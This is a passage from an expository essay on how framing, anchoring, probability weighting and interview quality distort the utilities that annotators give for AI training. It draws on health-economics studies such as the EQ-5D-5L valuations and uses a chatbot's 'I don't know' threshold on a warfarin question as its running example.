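The same effect makes the study's overall reliability higher than it would be in training. For the average of all six qualities, one clinician's reliability was 0.272 across all the answers, which implies that 11 clinicians would be enough to reach 0.8. Much of the variation came from the AI system's answers scoring higher than the clinicians'. Among the AI system's answers alone, reliability was 0.154, so reaching 0.8 would take 22 clinicians. A developer who trains a model on its own outputs has to distinguish between answers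 that all come from the same system.

The formula also assumes that clinicians' errors are independent, so it takes no account of mistakes they all share.

### Disagreement between people and inconsistency within one

Clinicians' ratings can differ because the clinicians hold firm but different views, for example about how much detail a patient needs, or because each clinician rates inconsistently. Nobody in the diabetes study rated the same answer twice, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

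The table shows two ways to get a reliability of 0.27 for one clinician. In each row, the total variation in ratings is 100.

| | Differences between answers | Lasting differences of opinion | Chance | Agreement between clinicians | Agreement with own earlier rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm opinions | 27 | 50 | 23 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Unsteady ratings | 27 | 10 | 63 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

If clinicians have firm opinions, asking the same person again adds little. Asking more clinicians would give a stable average, but the developer would still have to decide whether an average of conflicting views is what users need. If each clinician's ratings vary from one time to the next, asking the same clinician repeatedly removes much of the error, and there is less conflict to resolve.

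Dsouza and Kovatchev's data allow a rough comparison of how well annotators agree with themselves and with each other. When the same annotator rated answers and also compared them, the two formats agreed on the better answer with a kappa of 0.50. Agreement between two different annotators using the same format was only a little lower, with a kappa of about 0.4. Changing the format adds some disagreement of its own, so an annotator who repeated exactly the same task might be more consistent. Even so, the workers who rated the same words twice for Kiritchenko and Mohammad often gave a different number the second time.

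Some disagreement about health utilities is clearly lasting. Morimoto and Fukui cite a breast cancer study in which patients gave the highest utilities and healthy medical staff the lowest. Patients know things about their illness that others must imagine, so the gap is not random error, and surveying more people from either group would not close it.

The choice of method can determine whether a disagreement between groups is visible. In the childbirth study, patients, professionals and members of the public differed in how much weight they gave to the baby's health. These differences accounted for 14% of the variation in time trade-off values but less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The ratings did show that some groups gave higher values overall, but a researcher using only ratings would have missed the disagreement about the baby's health.

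## Do wording, starting points and risk push the answers in one direction?

Averaging many replies reduces random inconsistency but not an error that everyone shares. If the wording of a question leads people to overvalue "I don't know" by 0.1, a reward model trained on their replies will learn the error as if it were a preference.

Psychologists and economists have found several shared errors by giving similar groups different versions of the same question. Many of the consequences for AI training data are still inferences, because few of these experiments involved annotators.

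### Survival rates and death rates

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants read how many patients would live:

| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Survive the treatment | 90 | 100 |
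| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Others read the same facts stated as deaths, with totals of 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. All three groups found surgery more attractive when they read about survival. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% of participants chose radiation when they saw survival figures and 44% when they saw death figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

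Psychologists call this a framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of dying during treatment from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%.

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, offer a simpler explanation. The deaths are running totals, so the 32 who die within a year include the 10 who die during surgery. Some readers add the numbers together and conclude that surgery kills 108 patients out of 100. With the original wording, 81% of participants chose surgery after reading about survival and 20% after reading about deaths. When Macchi and Zulato rewrote the deaths as 10 during surgery, "22 more" within a year and "34 more" within five years, 73% chose surgery in the survival version and 71% in the version about deaths.

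This is strong evidence that misreading caused most of the effect in their own experiments. Misreading may explain less of the original result, where the gap between the two versions was less than half as large. Macchi and Zulato also cite two earlier studies that avoided running totals, only one of which still found a framing effect. A misread question and a distorted preference cause the same trouble for a developer, because either one pushes most people's answers in one direction. Asking for comparisons wouldn't avoid the problem, since McNeil and colleagues' participants chose between two options.

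A question about warfarin could describe the same model as right for 90 users in 100 or wrong for 10 in 100. By analogy with the cancer experiment, the second wording should lead annotators to give "I don't know" a higher utility, but this is an inference.

The way a scale describes "I don't know" could matter too. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
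- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (84%) took the sure gain, and most (87%) gambled to avoid the sure loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two less popular choices together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined results directly, everyone chose the better pair.

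Developers can score a correct answer, "I don't know" and a mistake as 1, 0.9 and 0, or as 0, −1 and −10, without changing which decision is best. But "I don't know" is a sure gain on the first scale and a sure loss on the second, so annotators might choose it on the first scale but risk an answer on the second.

Some direct evidence comes from annotation, including the reworded harm ratings described earlier and a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, in which about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores to prompts with the same meaning. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test, in which people made 2,400 judgments of whether claims were true. How often they accepted false claims depended on the wording, for example whether it was emotional or appealed to prestige. A difference that large would arise about 4% of the time if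 wording had no effect. Wording had no detectable effect on people who knew little about the topic, but it did affect people who said they knew it well, so hiring knowledgeable annotators may not solve the problem. These judgments were labels, however, and wording could affect utilities more or less.

Language models can also respond to framing, which matters for projects such as UtilityBench that use them in place of people. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), three annotators rated 140 pairs of replies on a five-point scale. In each pair, a model gave advice on the same decision, described once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. The annotators rated the advice given after the loss version higher for how risky it made the action seem (3.51 against 3.24) and for how directive it was (3.55 against 3.23).

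### The first offer

If the interviewer in a time trade-off first offers two healthy years in place of ten years of illness, people may settle on fewer healthy years than if the first offer is nine. This is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and don't move far enough from it.

Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016), in *Influenced from the start*, tested this in a web study of 1,249 Norwegians. In the main experiment, 484 of them valued eight health states. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of 11 first offers, corresponding to utilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. After each choice the offer changed by one year, until the person had no preference between the two lives.

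People who started at the top of the range gave utilities about 0.19 higher, on average, than people who started at the bottom. This estimate leaves out 73 people whose answers suggested they had misunderstood the task. With them included, the difference was 0.37. The larger figure probably overstates anchoring among people who understood the task, but the smaller one may understate it. The researchers excluded anyone who valued all eight states at or below death, and a low starting point could itself lead people to do that.

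Some participants might have accepted the first offer just to finish sooner. When Augestad and colleagues removed all such replies, the effect shrank only from 0.19 to 0.16.

The other 765 people took a time trade-off based on the standard British procedure, which opens by comparing the illness with immediate death. Starting some of them with an offer of five healthy years instead raised utilities by 0.09 after exclusions. A third of the people who started with immediate death met the exclusion criteria, compared with 9% of the others, so part of the difference may come from the first question being confusing or upsetting rather than from the number in it.

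The order of the eight health states and the relative distances between them hardly changed with the first offer. Anchoring might therefore matter little to a developer who needs only the relative sizes of improvements. A threshold for answering is more vulnerable to anchoring, because it depends on exactly where "I don't know" falls between a wrong answer and a correct one.

Augestad and colleagues say researchers have not yet established whether the anchoring effect is equally strong in a standard gamble. If it is, starting the search at a 50% chance of a correct answer instead of 100% would lower the utility of "I don't know" by about 0.1. For the warfarin question, the utility would fall from 0.9 to 0.8, and the equivalent penalty for a mistake from 9 points to 4. Augestad and colleagues suggest that an interviewer might weaken anchoring by keeping people engaged, but annotators usually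 work alone.

#### Suggestions from a language model

Annotators increasingly see a language model's suggestion before they judge an item, which could anchor their judgment. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to mark themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or the open model Llama.

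A majority of annotators chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, but between 81% and 87% when they could see those labels, depending on how the screen displayed them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster.

Unlike an arbitrary first offer, a suggestion may be right, so following it can be sensible. But the suggestions also changed the results. Annotators without help found four excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw suggestions found 19. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against labels that its suggestions had influenced, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

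The experiment also shows why agreement between annotators is poor evidence that they are right, since annotators who see the same suggestion will agree more often whether or not it is correct. If a slider for the utility of "I don't know" opened at a model's suggested number, annotators' answers would probably cluster around it, although Schroeder and colleagues tested only labels. The annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) guards against this by hiding the model's output until annotators have made their own judgment. Replacing the annotators with language models may not help, since *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes several experiments in which models' estimates moved towards a high or low number in the prompt.

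### How long the outcome lasts

Health researchers often ask people to imagine ten years of illness, mainly by convention. *The time horizon matters* (Matza, Boye and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the length of time affects people's answers. The researchers interviewed 101 people in London about three descriptions of arthritis of the hip. Each person valued the descriptions over ten years and over 20, 30, 40 or 50 years, whichever was closest to how much longer they expected to live.

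| Severity | Time trade-off, ten years | Time trade-off, remaining life | Standard gamble, ten years | Standard gamble, remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Moderate | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Severe | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

All six averages were lower over the longer period, but only three of the differences were statistically significant. In an earlier round with about 35 people, the gamble value for moderate arthritis fell from 0.85 to 0.76.

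One possible cause is that people care less about distant years and so give them up more readily. In the earlier example, someone values each year 5% less than the one before and considers seven healthy years equal to ten years with headaches. The same person would accept about 21 healthy years in place of 40 with headaches, so the calculated utility would fall from 0.7 to 0.52. That is a much larger drop than Matza and colleagues found. Caring less about distant years also can't explain why the gamble values fell, because both options in the gamble last equally long. Perhaps people find a health problem harder to bear when it will last for the rest of their lives.

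Annotators may have to guess how often a user will receive a particular reply. A user who asks about warfarin and gets "I don't know" once has to call the pharmacist. If the chatbot gives that reply every day, the user may stop using it. Annotators who imagine a single conversation would probably give "I don't know" a higher utility than those who imagine a year of conversations, so instructions that suggest either one could shift everyone's answers.

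### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Slovic's argument that people construct their preferences rests mainly on cases where they choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to test for this contradiction. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize and the other a lower chance of a large prize, as in this pair:

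- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average the bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Participants first chose between the bets in each pair. Later they saw each bet separately and named a price for it.

In the first experiment, 173 students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite contradiction, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. If careless replies had caused the contradictions, both kinds should have been common.

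The table gives the results of all three experiments, calculated from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

| Experiment | Price requested | Safer bet chosen, riskier bet priced higher | Riskier bet chosen, safer bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary money | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary money | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real money | Selling | 56% | 11% |

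Each percentage is a share of the times people had chosen that bet. The pattern persisted despite real money and careful instructions, although 14 people is a small sample. One student in that experiment chose a safe bet over a risky one three times, but priced the safe one at 400 points each time and the risky one at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he told Lichtenstein and Slovic that he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

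Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little. When choosing, they have no such starting point. The students in their study asked, on average, $3.56 more for the riskier bets than those bets were worth. Buyers in the second experiment offered slightly less than the riskier bets were worth, and reversed their preferences less often.

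In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) considered whether reversals come from circular preferences or from breaking other rules of expected utility. They concluded that the main cause is that people overprice bets with a small chance of a large prize. People give extra weight to features measured in the same units as their answer, so the size of the prize counts for more when they name a price than when they choose between bets.

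*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found a similar difference between ratings and rankings of chatbot answers. Annotators explained their rankings in terms of differences between the answers, and usually at greater length than their ratings. In one case where the ratings and rankings contradicted each other, people who ranked the two answers said the one they rejected was "a bit unnatural" compared with the other. The paper attributes the contradictions to systematic effects of the format, but the explanations cover only 50 pairs of answers and can't show how large the effects are.

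For willingness to pay, the theory suggests that annotators would give too much weight to benefits they can easily express in money. They might pay more for a better answer about a tax refund than for a better answer about grief, yet choose to improve the grief answer if asked which matters more. This prediction still needs testing. Such reversals probably don't dominate Whitfill and Slocum's data, because the amounts usually favored the model that annotators preferred overall. Lichtenstein and Slovic also chose their bets to produce reversals, so most pairs of chatbot answers should produce fewer.

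### Why gambles give high utilities

People treat the difference between a 90% chance and certainty as more important than the difference between 50% and 60%, although both are ten percentage points. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight, *w*, that people give to a stated probability, *p*:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, people use probabilities as stated. Tversky and Kahneman studied 25 graduate students' choices between monetary gambles and estimated that γ was typically 0.61 for gains.

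In the earlier gamble about warfarin, the usual formula turned the annotator's reply of 90% into a utility of 0.90 for "I don't know". But if the annotator weights probabilities in this way, the gamble feels worth *w*(0.9). Raising 0.9 and 0.1 to the power of 0.61 gives 0.938 and 0.245, which add up to 1.183. Raising that sum to the power of 1/0.61 gives 1.318, so:

*w*(0.9) = 0.938 / 1.318 ≈ 0.71

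The utility behind the annotator's reply is therefore about 0.71, and the equivalent penalty for a wrong answer falls from 9 points to about 2.5. The table shows the same calculation for other replies.

| Stated chance | Utility after correction | Penalty before correction | Penalty after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.61 | 4 | 1.5 |
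| 90% | 0.71 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 99 | 10 |

Probability weighting raises most utilities measured with gambles but lowers those below about a third, including the 0.2 for the album question. The penalty for a mistake changes most on questions where a mistake is most serious.

Loss aversion pushes in the same direction. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point and react more strongly to losses. An annotator may treat "I don't know" as the reference point, since it is the outcome they can have for certain. A correct answer is then a gain of 1 − *u* and a wrong answer is a loss of *u*. If losses count λ times as much as gains, the annotator is indifferent when:

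*p* × (1 − *u*) = λ × (1 − *p*) × *u*

When *p* is 0.9 and λ is 2, *u* is about 0.82 and the penalty is 4.5, half of what the usual formula gives. If the annotator also weights both probabilities by the 1992 formula, *u* falls to about 0.66 and the penalty to 1.9.

These corrections are too uncertain to apply automatically. In the angina study described earlier, the gamble value for severe angina was 0.71. Correcting for probability weighting would lower it to 0.54, close to the time trade-off value of 0.53. But the same correction would lower the value for moderate angina from 0.90 to 0.71, well below the time trade-off value of 0.83. In Matza and colleagues' ten-year questions, it would lower the gamble value for moderate arthritis from 0.77 to 0.58, compared with a time trade-off value of 0.74. Time trade-off values may themselves be too high, because people who dislike losses will also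 resist giving up years of life. Even so, the comparison suggests that a formula based on students' choices about money can overcorrect health values.

A developer also has to decide why an annotator said 90%. If the annotator treats a 90% chance as 90% but thinks a mistake about warfarin would be terrible, the threshold should stay at 0.90. If the annotator treats 90% as closer to 71%, that is an error about probability, and a model serving thousands of people shouldn't copy it. Both annotators say 90%, but a model that is 80% sure should abstain for the first and answer for the second.

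### Prices nobody has to pay

Willingness-to-pay questions don't involve gambles, so probability weighting matters less. They have other problems, which economists have studied mostly by asking people to value products and environmental protection.

People usually offer more when they don't have to pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared stated and real payments across 28 studies. In the median case, the stated amount was 1.35 times the real one, and in some studies the gap was several times larger.

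Whitfill and Slocum's annotators never paid for the answers they preferred, so their amounts may also be too high. Exaggerating every amount by 35% would do no harm, because the unit of a utility is arbitrary, but uneven exaggeration would distort the data. An annotator who wants to appear responsible might inflate the amount for safer medical advice but give an honest amount for better spelling. Another might inflate only the amount for spelling, because it is easy to imagine paying a small sum.

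#### When ten times as much is worth the same

Stated prices often respond too little to quantity, which economists call scope insensitivity. For *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Separate groups offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A common explanation is that people picture one oil-soaked bird and price the feeling it produces, however many birds would be saved.

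This is an extreme case. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reviewed other surveys and found that people usually offered more for larger quantities. But offers can increase with quantity by far too little, which is the larger concern for AI training.

In Whitfill and Slocum's example of two models, correcting the dangerous medical advice is worth 500 times as much as each small improvement in style. Suppose annotators state amounts with a ratio of only 49 to 1, about the ratio between the high and low amounts quoted earlier from Whitfill and Slocum's dataset. A developer using these amounts would still correctly prefer the safer model to one that improves the style of two answers, but would wrongly prefer a model that improves the style of 60 answers and leaves the dangerous advice in place. Amounts compressed in this way could therefore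 pass simple tests and still mislead a developer when one model makes many trivial improvements but misses a serious one.

#### Prices from an arbitrary number

An anchor can affect how much people will pay even when it obviously contains no information. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy the product. Students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than students with below-median numbers, depending on the product.

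The students still distinguished sensibly between products. Nearly all offered more for the better of two wines, for example. Ariely and colleagues concluded that people know roughly how products compare but have little idea what each is worth in dollars, so a random number can set the overall level of their offers.

Later experiments found smaller effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found only weak anchoring with random numbers and everyday products. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated another of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, which asked people how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect than the original. Random anchors therefore probably matter less than the 2003 results suggest. An example price in a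 developer's instructions could have a stronger influence, because annotators might reasonably take it as a hint about what the developer considers normal.

The harm from an anchor depends on how it changes the amounts. Whitfill and Slocum's method of dividing by each person's standard deviation would completely remove the effect if a high example price led an annotator to double every amount, but would not help if it led them to add $1 to every amount. An improvement worth $6.34 would then rise to $7.34 and one worth $0.13 to $1.13, so the first would count about 6.5 times as much as the second instead of about 49 times.

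## Can better procedures repair the answers?

If annotators' utilities are inconsistent or biased, developers could ask for them differently or correct the numbers afterwards. Health researchers have tried both. Their longest effort has been with EQ-5D, a questionnaire that health services use to measure how much treatments help.

### Training and checking interviewers

The newer version of the questionnaire, EQ-5D-5L, can describe the 3,125 health states mentioned earlier, and a value set gives each one a utility. The EuroQol Group, which develops the questionnaire, wrote a standard interview so that countries could produce comparable value sets. Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) describe the interview in *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work*. The interviewer demonstrates the time trade-off using life in a wheelchair. The person values ten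 health states, then picks the better state in each of seven pairs.

The first studies, in 2012 and 2013, had serious problems. Roughly 20% of people gave some health state a lower value than the worst state the questionnaire can describe. Values clustered at a few numbers, and mild illness received surprisingly low values. The software had recorded every mouse click, which helped EuroQol find out why. Some interviewers never explained how to value a state worse than death, and their respondents gave no negative values. Other interviewers rushed the example, and some people stopped after only a few choices. The search takes more steps to reach a high utility than a middling one, so stopping early probably lowered the values for mild illness.

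EuroQol then added three practice states and began checking interviewers' work during each study. Its software flags an interview if any of these things happens:

- The interviewer doesn't show how to value a state worse than death.
- The interviewer spends less than three minutes on the wheelchair example.
- The person values all ten states in under five minutes.
- The person values the worst state at least 0.5 above the state they value lowest.

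If the software flags four of an interviewer's first ten interviews, researchers delete all ten and retrain the interviewer. Interviewers who fail again leave the team.

*Quality Control Process for EQ-5D-5L Valuation Studies* (Ramos-Goñi, Oppe and colleagues, 2016) compares studies in Spain and the Netherlands before and after this change. *Employing quality control and feedback to the EQ-5D-5L valuation protocol* (Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in Indonesia, where the team threw out its first 98 interviews and retrained everyone.

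| Country | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Interviews that broke the protocol | 87% | 5% |
| Netherlands | Interviews that broke the protocol | 20% | 8% |
| Indonesia | Flagged interviews | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Indonesia | Interviews flagged for valuing the worst state too high | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| Indonesia | Valuations of exactly 0 | 28.1% | 3.9% |

Most of the flags concern time and instructions, so interviewers can avoid them by slowing down and showing every screen. Changes in the answers are better evidence of improvement. The number of inconsistent respondents fell by 23.2% in Spain and 23.6% in the Netherlands, though in Spain the number of broken protocols fell much more. The practice states, which EuroQol introduced at the same time, may also have reduced inconsistency.

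Interviewers can also influence answers while trying to improve them. Some Indonesian respondents believed that their words were prayers, so they would not choose immediate death as an answer. Interviewers explained that they wanted an opinion, not a prayer. The explanation may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but it may also have led some people to abandon a sincere refusal.

The next version of the interview added a feedback screen, which ranks the health states by the values the person has just given them. The person can click on any state that seems out of place, which removes that answer without asking for a new one. Stolk and colleagues report that one in three people reconsidered at least one answer, and that this reduced the number of inconsistencies. EuroQol also tested a different search procedure and a warm-up in which people ranked the states first, but neither made much difference.

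Inconsistency has fallen but not disappeared. About one person in eight still misplaced the worst state in the face-to-face interviews from *Comparison of online and face-to-face valuation of the EQ-5D-5L*. Cameron and colleagues also based their interviews on the improved protocol, and a third of their patients contradicted themselves, but those patients were valuing treatment routines that differed much less than the EQ-5D states do.

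### The dispute over England's value set

*Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) based a value set for England on interviews with 996 people, using the first version of the protocol. The UK health department commissioned an independent review. The reviewers' paper, *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo, 2020), reports that 47% of participants valued more than a fifth of their states inconsistently, twice the rate for the older three-level questionnaire. Depending on which patterns the reviewers treated as serious, between 52% and 94% of participants gave at least one problematic answer.

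The value set's creators replied in *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England* (van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues, 2020) that the reviewers had counted ties as errors. Someone may value slight trouble walking the same as full health because they are unwilling to give up any time to avoid it. The reviewers had also compared the English data with an older dataset from which researchers had removed some respondents. When van Hout and colleagues used everyone's answers and the conventional definition, 56.7% of people in the English study had at least one inconsistency, compared with 75.2% in the older one. People in the older study had more chances to be inconsistent, because they valued 12 states instead of 10.

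Van Hout and colleagues also found that errors were spread almost evenly above and below zero, even among inconsistent answers. Errors like these mostly cancel out in an average. But the researchers measured each error against their own model's prediction, so this check can reveal little about bias that respondents share. If rushed interviews lowered everyone's values for mild illness, for example, the model would predict those lower values and the errors would still look balanced.

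Asking people whether they struggled doesn't reliably identify bad answers either. English participants who found the time trade-offs difficult gave fewer problematic answers, perhaps because people who weren't trying found the task easy. In Cameron and colleagues' study, by contrast, 71% of patients who gave inconsistent answers called the task difficult, compared with 35% of the others.

The economist Manski advised that using the first version of the protocol for England had been premature and that researchers should treat it as a pilot. NICE, which decides whether the health service in England should fund new treatments, kept using values from the early 1990s.

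The replacement study was much stricter. In *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (2023), Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues planned to use about 13 interviewers, compared with 48 in the English study, and to have an independent team inspect the data four times. They dropped the paired comparisons and used only time trade-offs. They published the results in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026). They interviewed 1,200 people, 92% of them by video, and excluded every value that a participant wanted to reconsider.

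NICE confirmed on August 27, 2026 that it would adopt the new values, as Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, published by a pharmaceutical industry association. In an analysis that NICE cites, the new values raised the cost per unit of health gained by an average of 59% for medicines that don't lengthen life.

The lowest utility in Devlin and colleagues' value set was higher than the lowest in the 1990s set. In the new set, which used better interviews, the worst state has a utility of −0.57, close to the −0.59 of the 1990s, according to the Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*. This drop fits EuroQol's finding that some early interviewers had skipped the questions about states worse than death. But both newer sets have higher utilities on average than the 1990s set, and a narrower range, so poor interviewing was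 probably not the main cause of that pattern. The questionnaire, the statistical models and public attitudes also changed, so the effect of the interviews is hard to isolate.

Rowen and colleagues needed 1,200 interviews to value 102 health states directly. A developer could conduct such interviews for a few important thresholds, but not for 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

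Even a well-trained interviewer can't stop people from giving too much weight to certainty or to losses. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001), Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed keeping the standard gamble but changing the formula that turns replies into utilities:

*u* = *w*⁺(*p*) / (*w*⁺(*p*) + λ × *w*⁻(1 − *p*))

Here *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ are the weights people give to the chances of a gain and of a loss, and λ is how much more strongly they feel losses than gains. The researchers took all three from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, in which λ is 2.25. With these values, a reply of 90% gives a utility of 0.65, almost the same as the result of the earlier calculation that combined probability weighting with loss aversion.

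They tested the correction on two kinds of gamble question. The usual one asks what probability would make a gamble as good as a sure outcome, and the other fixes the probability and asks what sure outcome would be as good as the gamble. The two should produce the same utilities, but they did so only after the correction. This is good evidence for the correction, because the estimates came from different people making different choices. Still, both questions could produce the same wrong utilities, and the earlier comparison with time trade-offs suggested that correcting health values in this way can change them too much.

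The formula also treats every annotator as typical, so it would wrongly lower an answer of 0.9 from someone who doesn't distort probabilities or give losses extra weight.

There is also an argument against correcting the annotator's answers when the model will face the same gamble as the annotator. Suppose the annotator says that a model with an 80% chance of being right about warfarin should abstain. If the developer corrects the threshold to 65%, the model will answer at 80%, which the annotator rejected. The reply is that misjudging a probability is a mistake, and a model shouldn't copy it.

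A short conversation could settle which of these is true. The developer could tell the annotator that if the model answers 100 people, 80 will get the right answer and 20 will hear that a dangerous combination is safe. If the annotator still prefers "I don't know" for all 100, the developer has good reason to keep the high threshold. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend their correction for cases where such a discussion is impossible. The correction is also more useful when developers use the number for something else, such as a reward in training, because then the annotator has never made the choice that the model faces.

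### Calculating utilities from choices

Another approach asks people to compare outcomes instead of giving numbers. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of the American system for allocating donor hearts. Six measures described each result, including the years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. In one pair, the second option offered 10.4 years of life per heart instead of 9.7, but transplants reached 57.2% of socio-economically disadvantaged patients instead of 62.6%.

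The method assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Every choice rules out some weights. If someone prefers a gain of 0.2 in years of life to a gain of 0.4 in waiting-list survival, they must give years of life more than twice the weight. The software uses the earlier answers to choose each new pair, so the range of possible weights shrinks quickly. If several possibilities remain after 30 questions, it switches to a slower method that is certain to reach an answer. People needed about 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. This method needs only one person because it infers amounts from what that person will give up, whereas best-worst scaling infers them from how often people choose an item.

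Zilberstein and colleagues then showed each person ten random pairs and checked whether the calculated weights predicted their choices. People could reply that a pair was "too close to call". The table gives the average share of correct predictions. With a margin of 0.1, a prediction that favors the wrong option still counts as correct if the predicted difference in utility is at most 0.1.

| Margin | All replies | Without "too close to call" |
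|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

The exclusion removes 12 replies and raises the last figure from 91.2% to 93.6%. It makes sense when there is no margin, because two calculated utilities are almost never exactly equal, so nearly every "too close to call" would count as a failure. It is harder to justify with a margin of 0.1. The percentages imply that the 93.6% figure omits about six real errors, in which the method put a pair more than 0.1 apart although the person saw little difference between them.

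The margin matters more than the exclusion. If the weights add up to 1, any option's utility for a person with the group's average weights would fall between 0.04 and 0.50, so a margin of 0.1 covers more than a fifth of the range. With that margin, even random choices would match the predictions well over half the time. The 80.0% match rate without a margin is easier to interpret, since guessing would score 50%.

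Zilberstein and colleagues also dropped everyone who quit, typically after about eight questions. The people who remained were probably more patient or found the task easier, so a company's annotators might be less predictable. The ten test questions came straight after the others and looked the same, so we can't tell from them whether people would give the same answers a month later or whether the wording biased everyone.

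The results were still useful. A policy designed around the average weights achieved 95% of the best utility possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current American system. A simple rule that maximized years of life reached 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on measuring the other five weights precisely.

A developer could copy the method by asking people to choose between two chatbots, each described by how often it gives correct answers, makes harmless mistakes, makes dangerous mistakes and says "I don't know". A few dozen choices might be enough to weight these four results. But someone would still have to decide which answers in the training data are dangerous. The method also depends on a short list of measures and a simple sum. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, the number of questions needed to find the best option for a group can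 grow exponentially with the number of measures.

### Cheaper checks for annotators

Most annotation projects can't afford trained interviewers, but they can borrow parts of these procedures.

| Procedure | Main cost | Effect on random error | Effect on shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat some items | One extra judgment per repeat | Measures it, and averaging reduces it | None |
| Vary the wording or starting number | Writing equivalent versions | Little | Measures it, and can sometimes correct it |
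| Give everyone the same reference examples | A few judgments per person | Little | Puts people on one scale, but a bad example misleads everyone |
| Show people their contradictions | An extra screen, and some lost answers | Removes slips | Helps if the contradiction comes from the wording |
| Tie pay to questions with known answers | Bonuses and expert time | Discourages guessing | Can correct false beliefs, but not values |

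Companies often check annotators against an expert. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works poorly for preferences because careful people can disagree. If the public is evenly split between two answers, a careful annotator and one who guesses will both match the expert half the time. The paper proposes checking whether annotators agree with themselves when they see the same item again.

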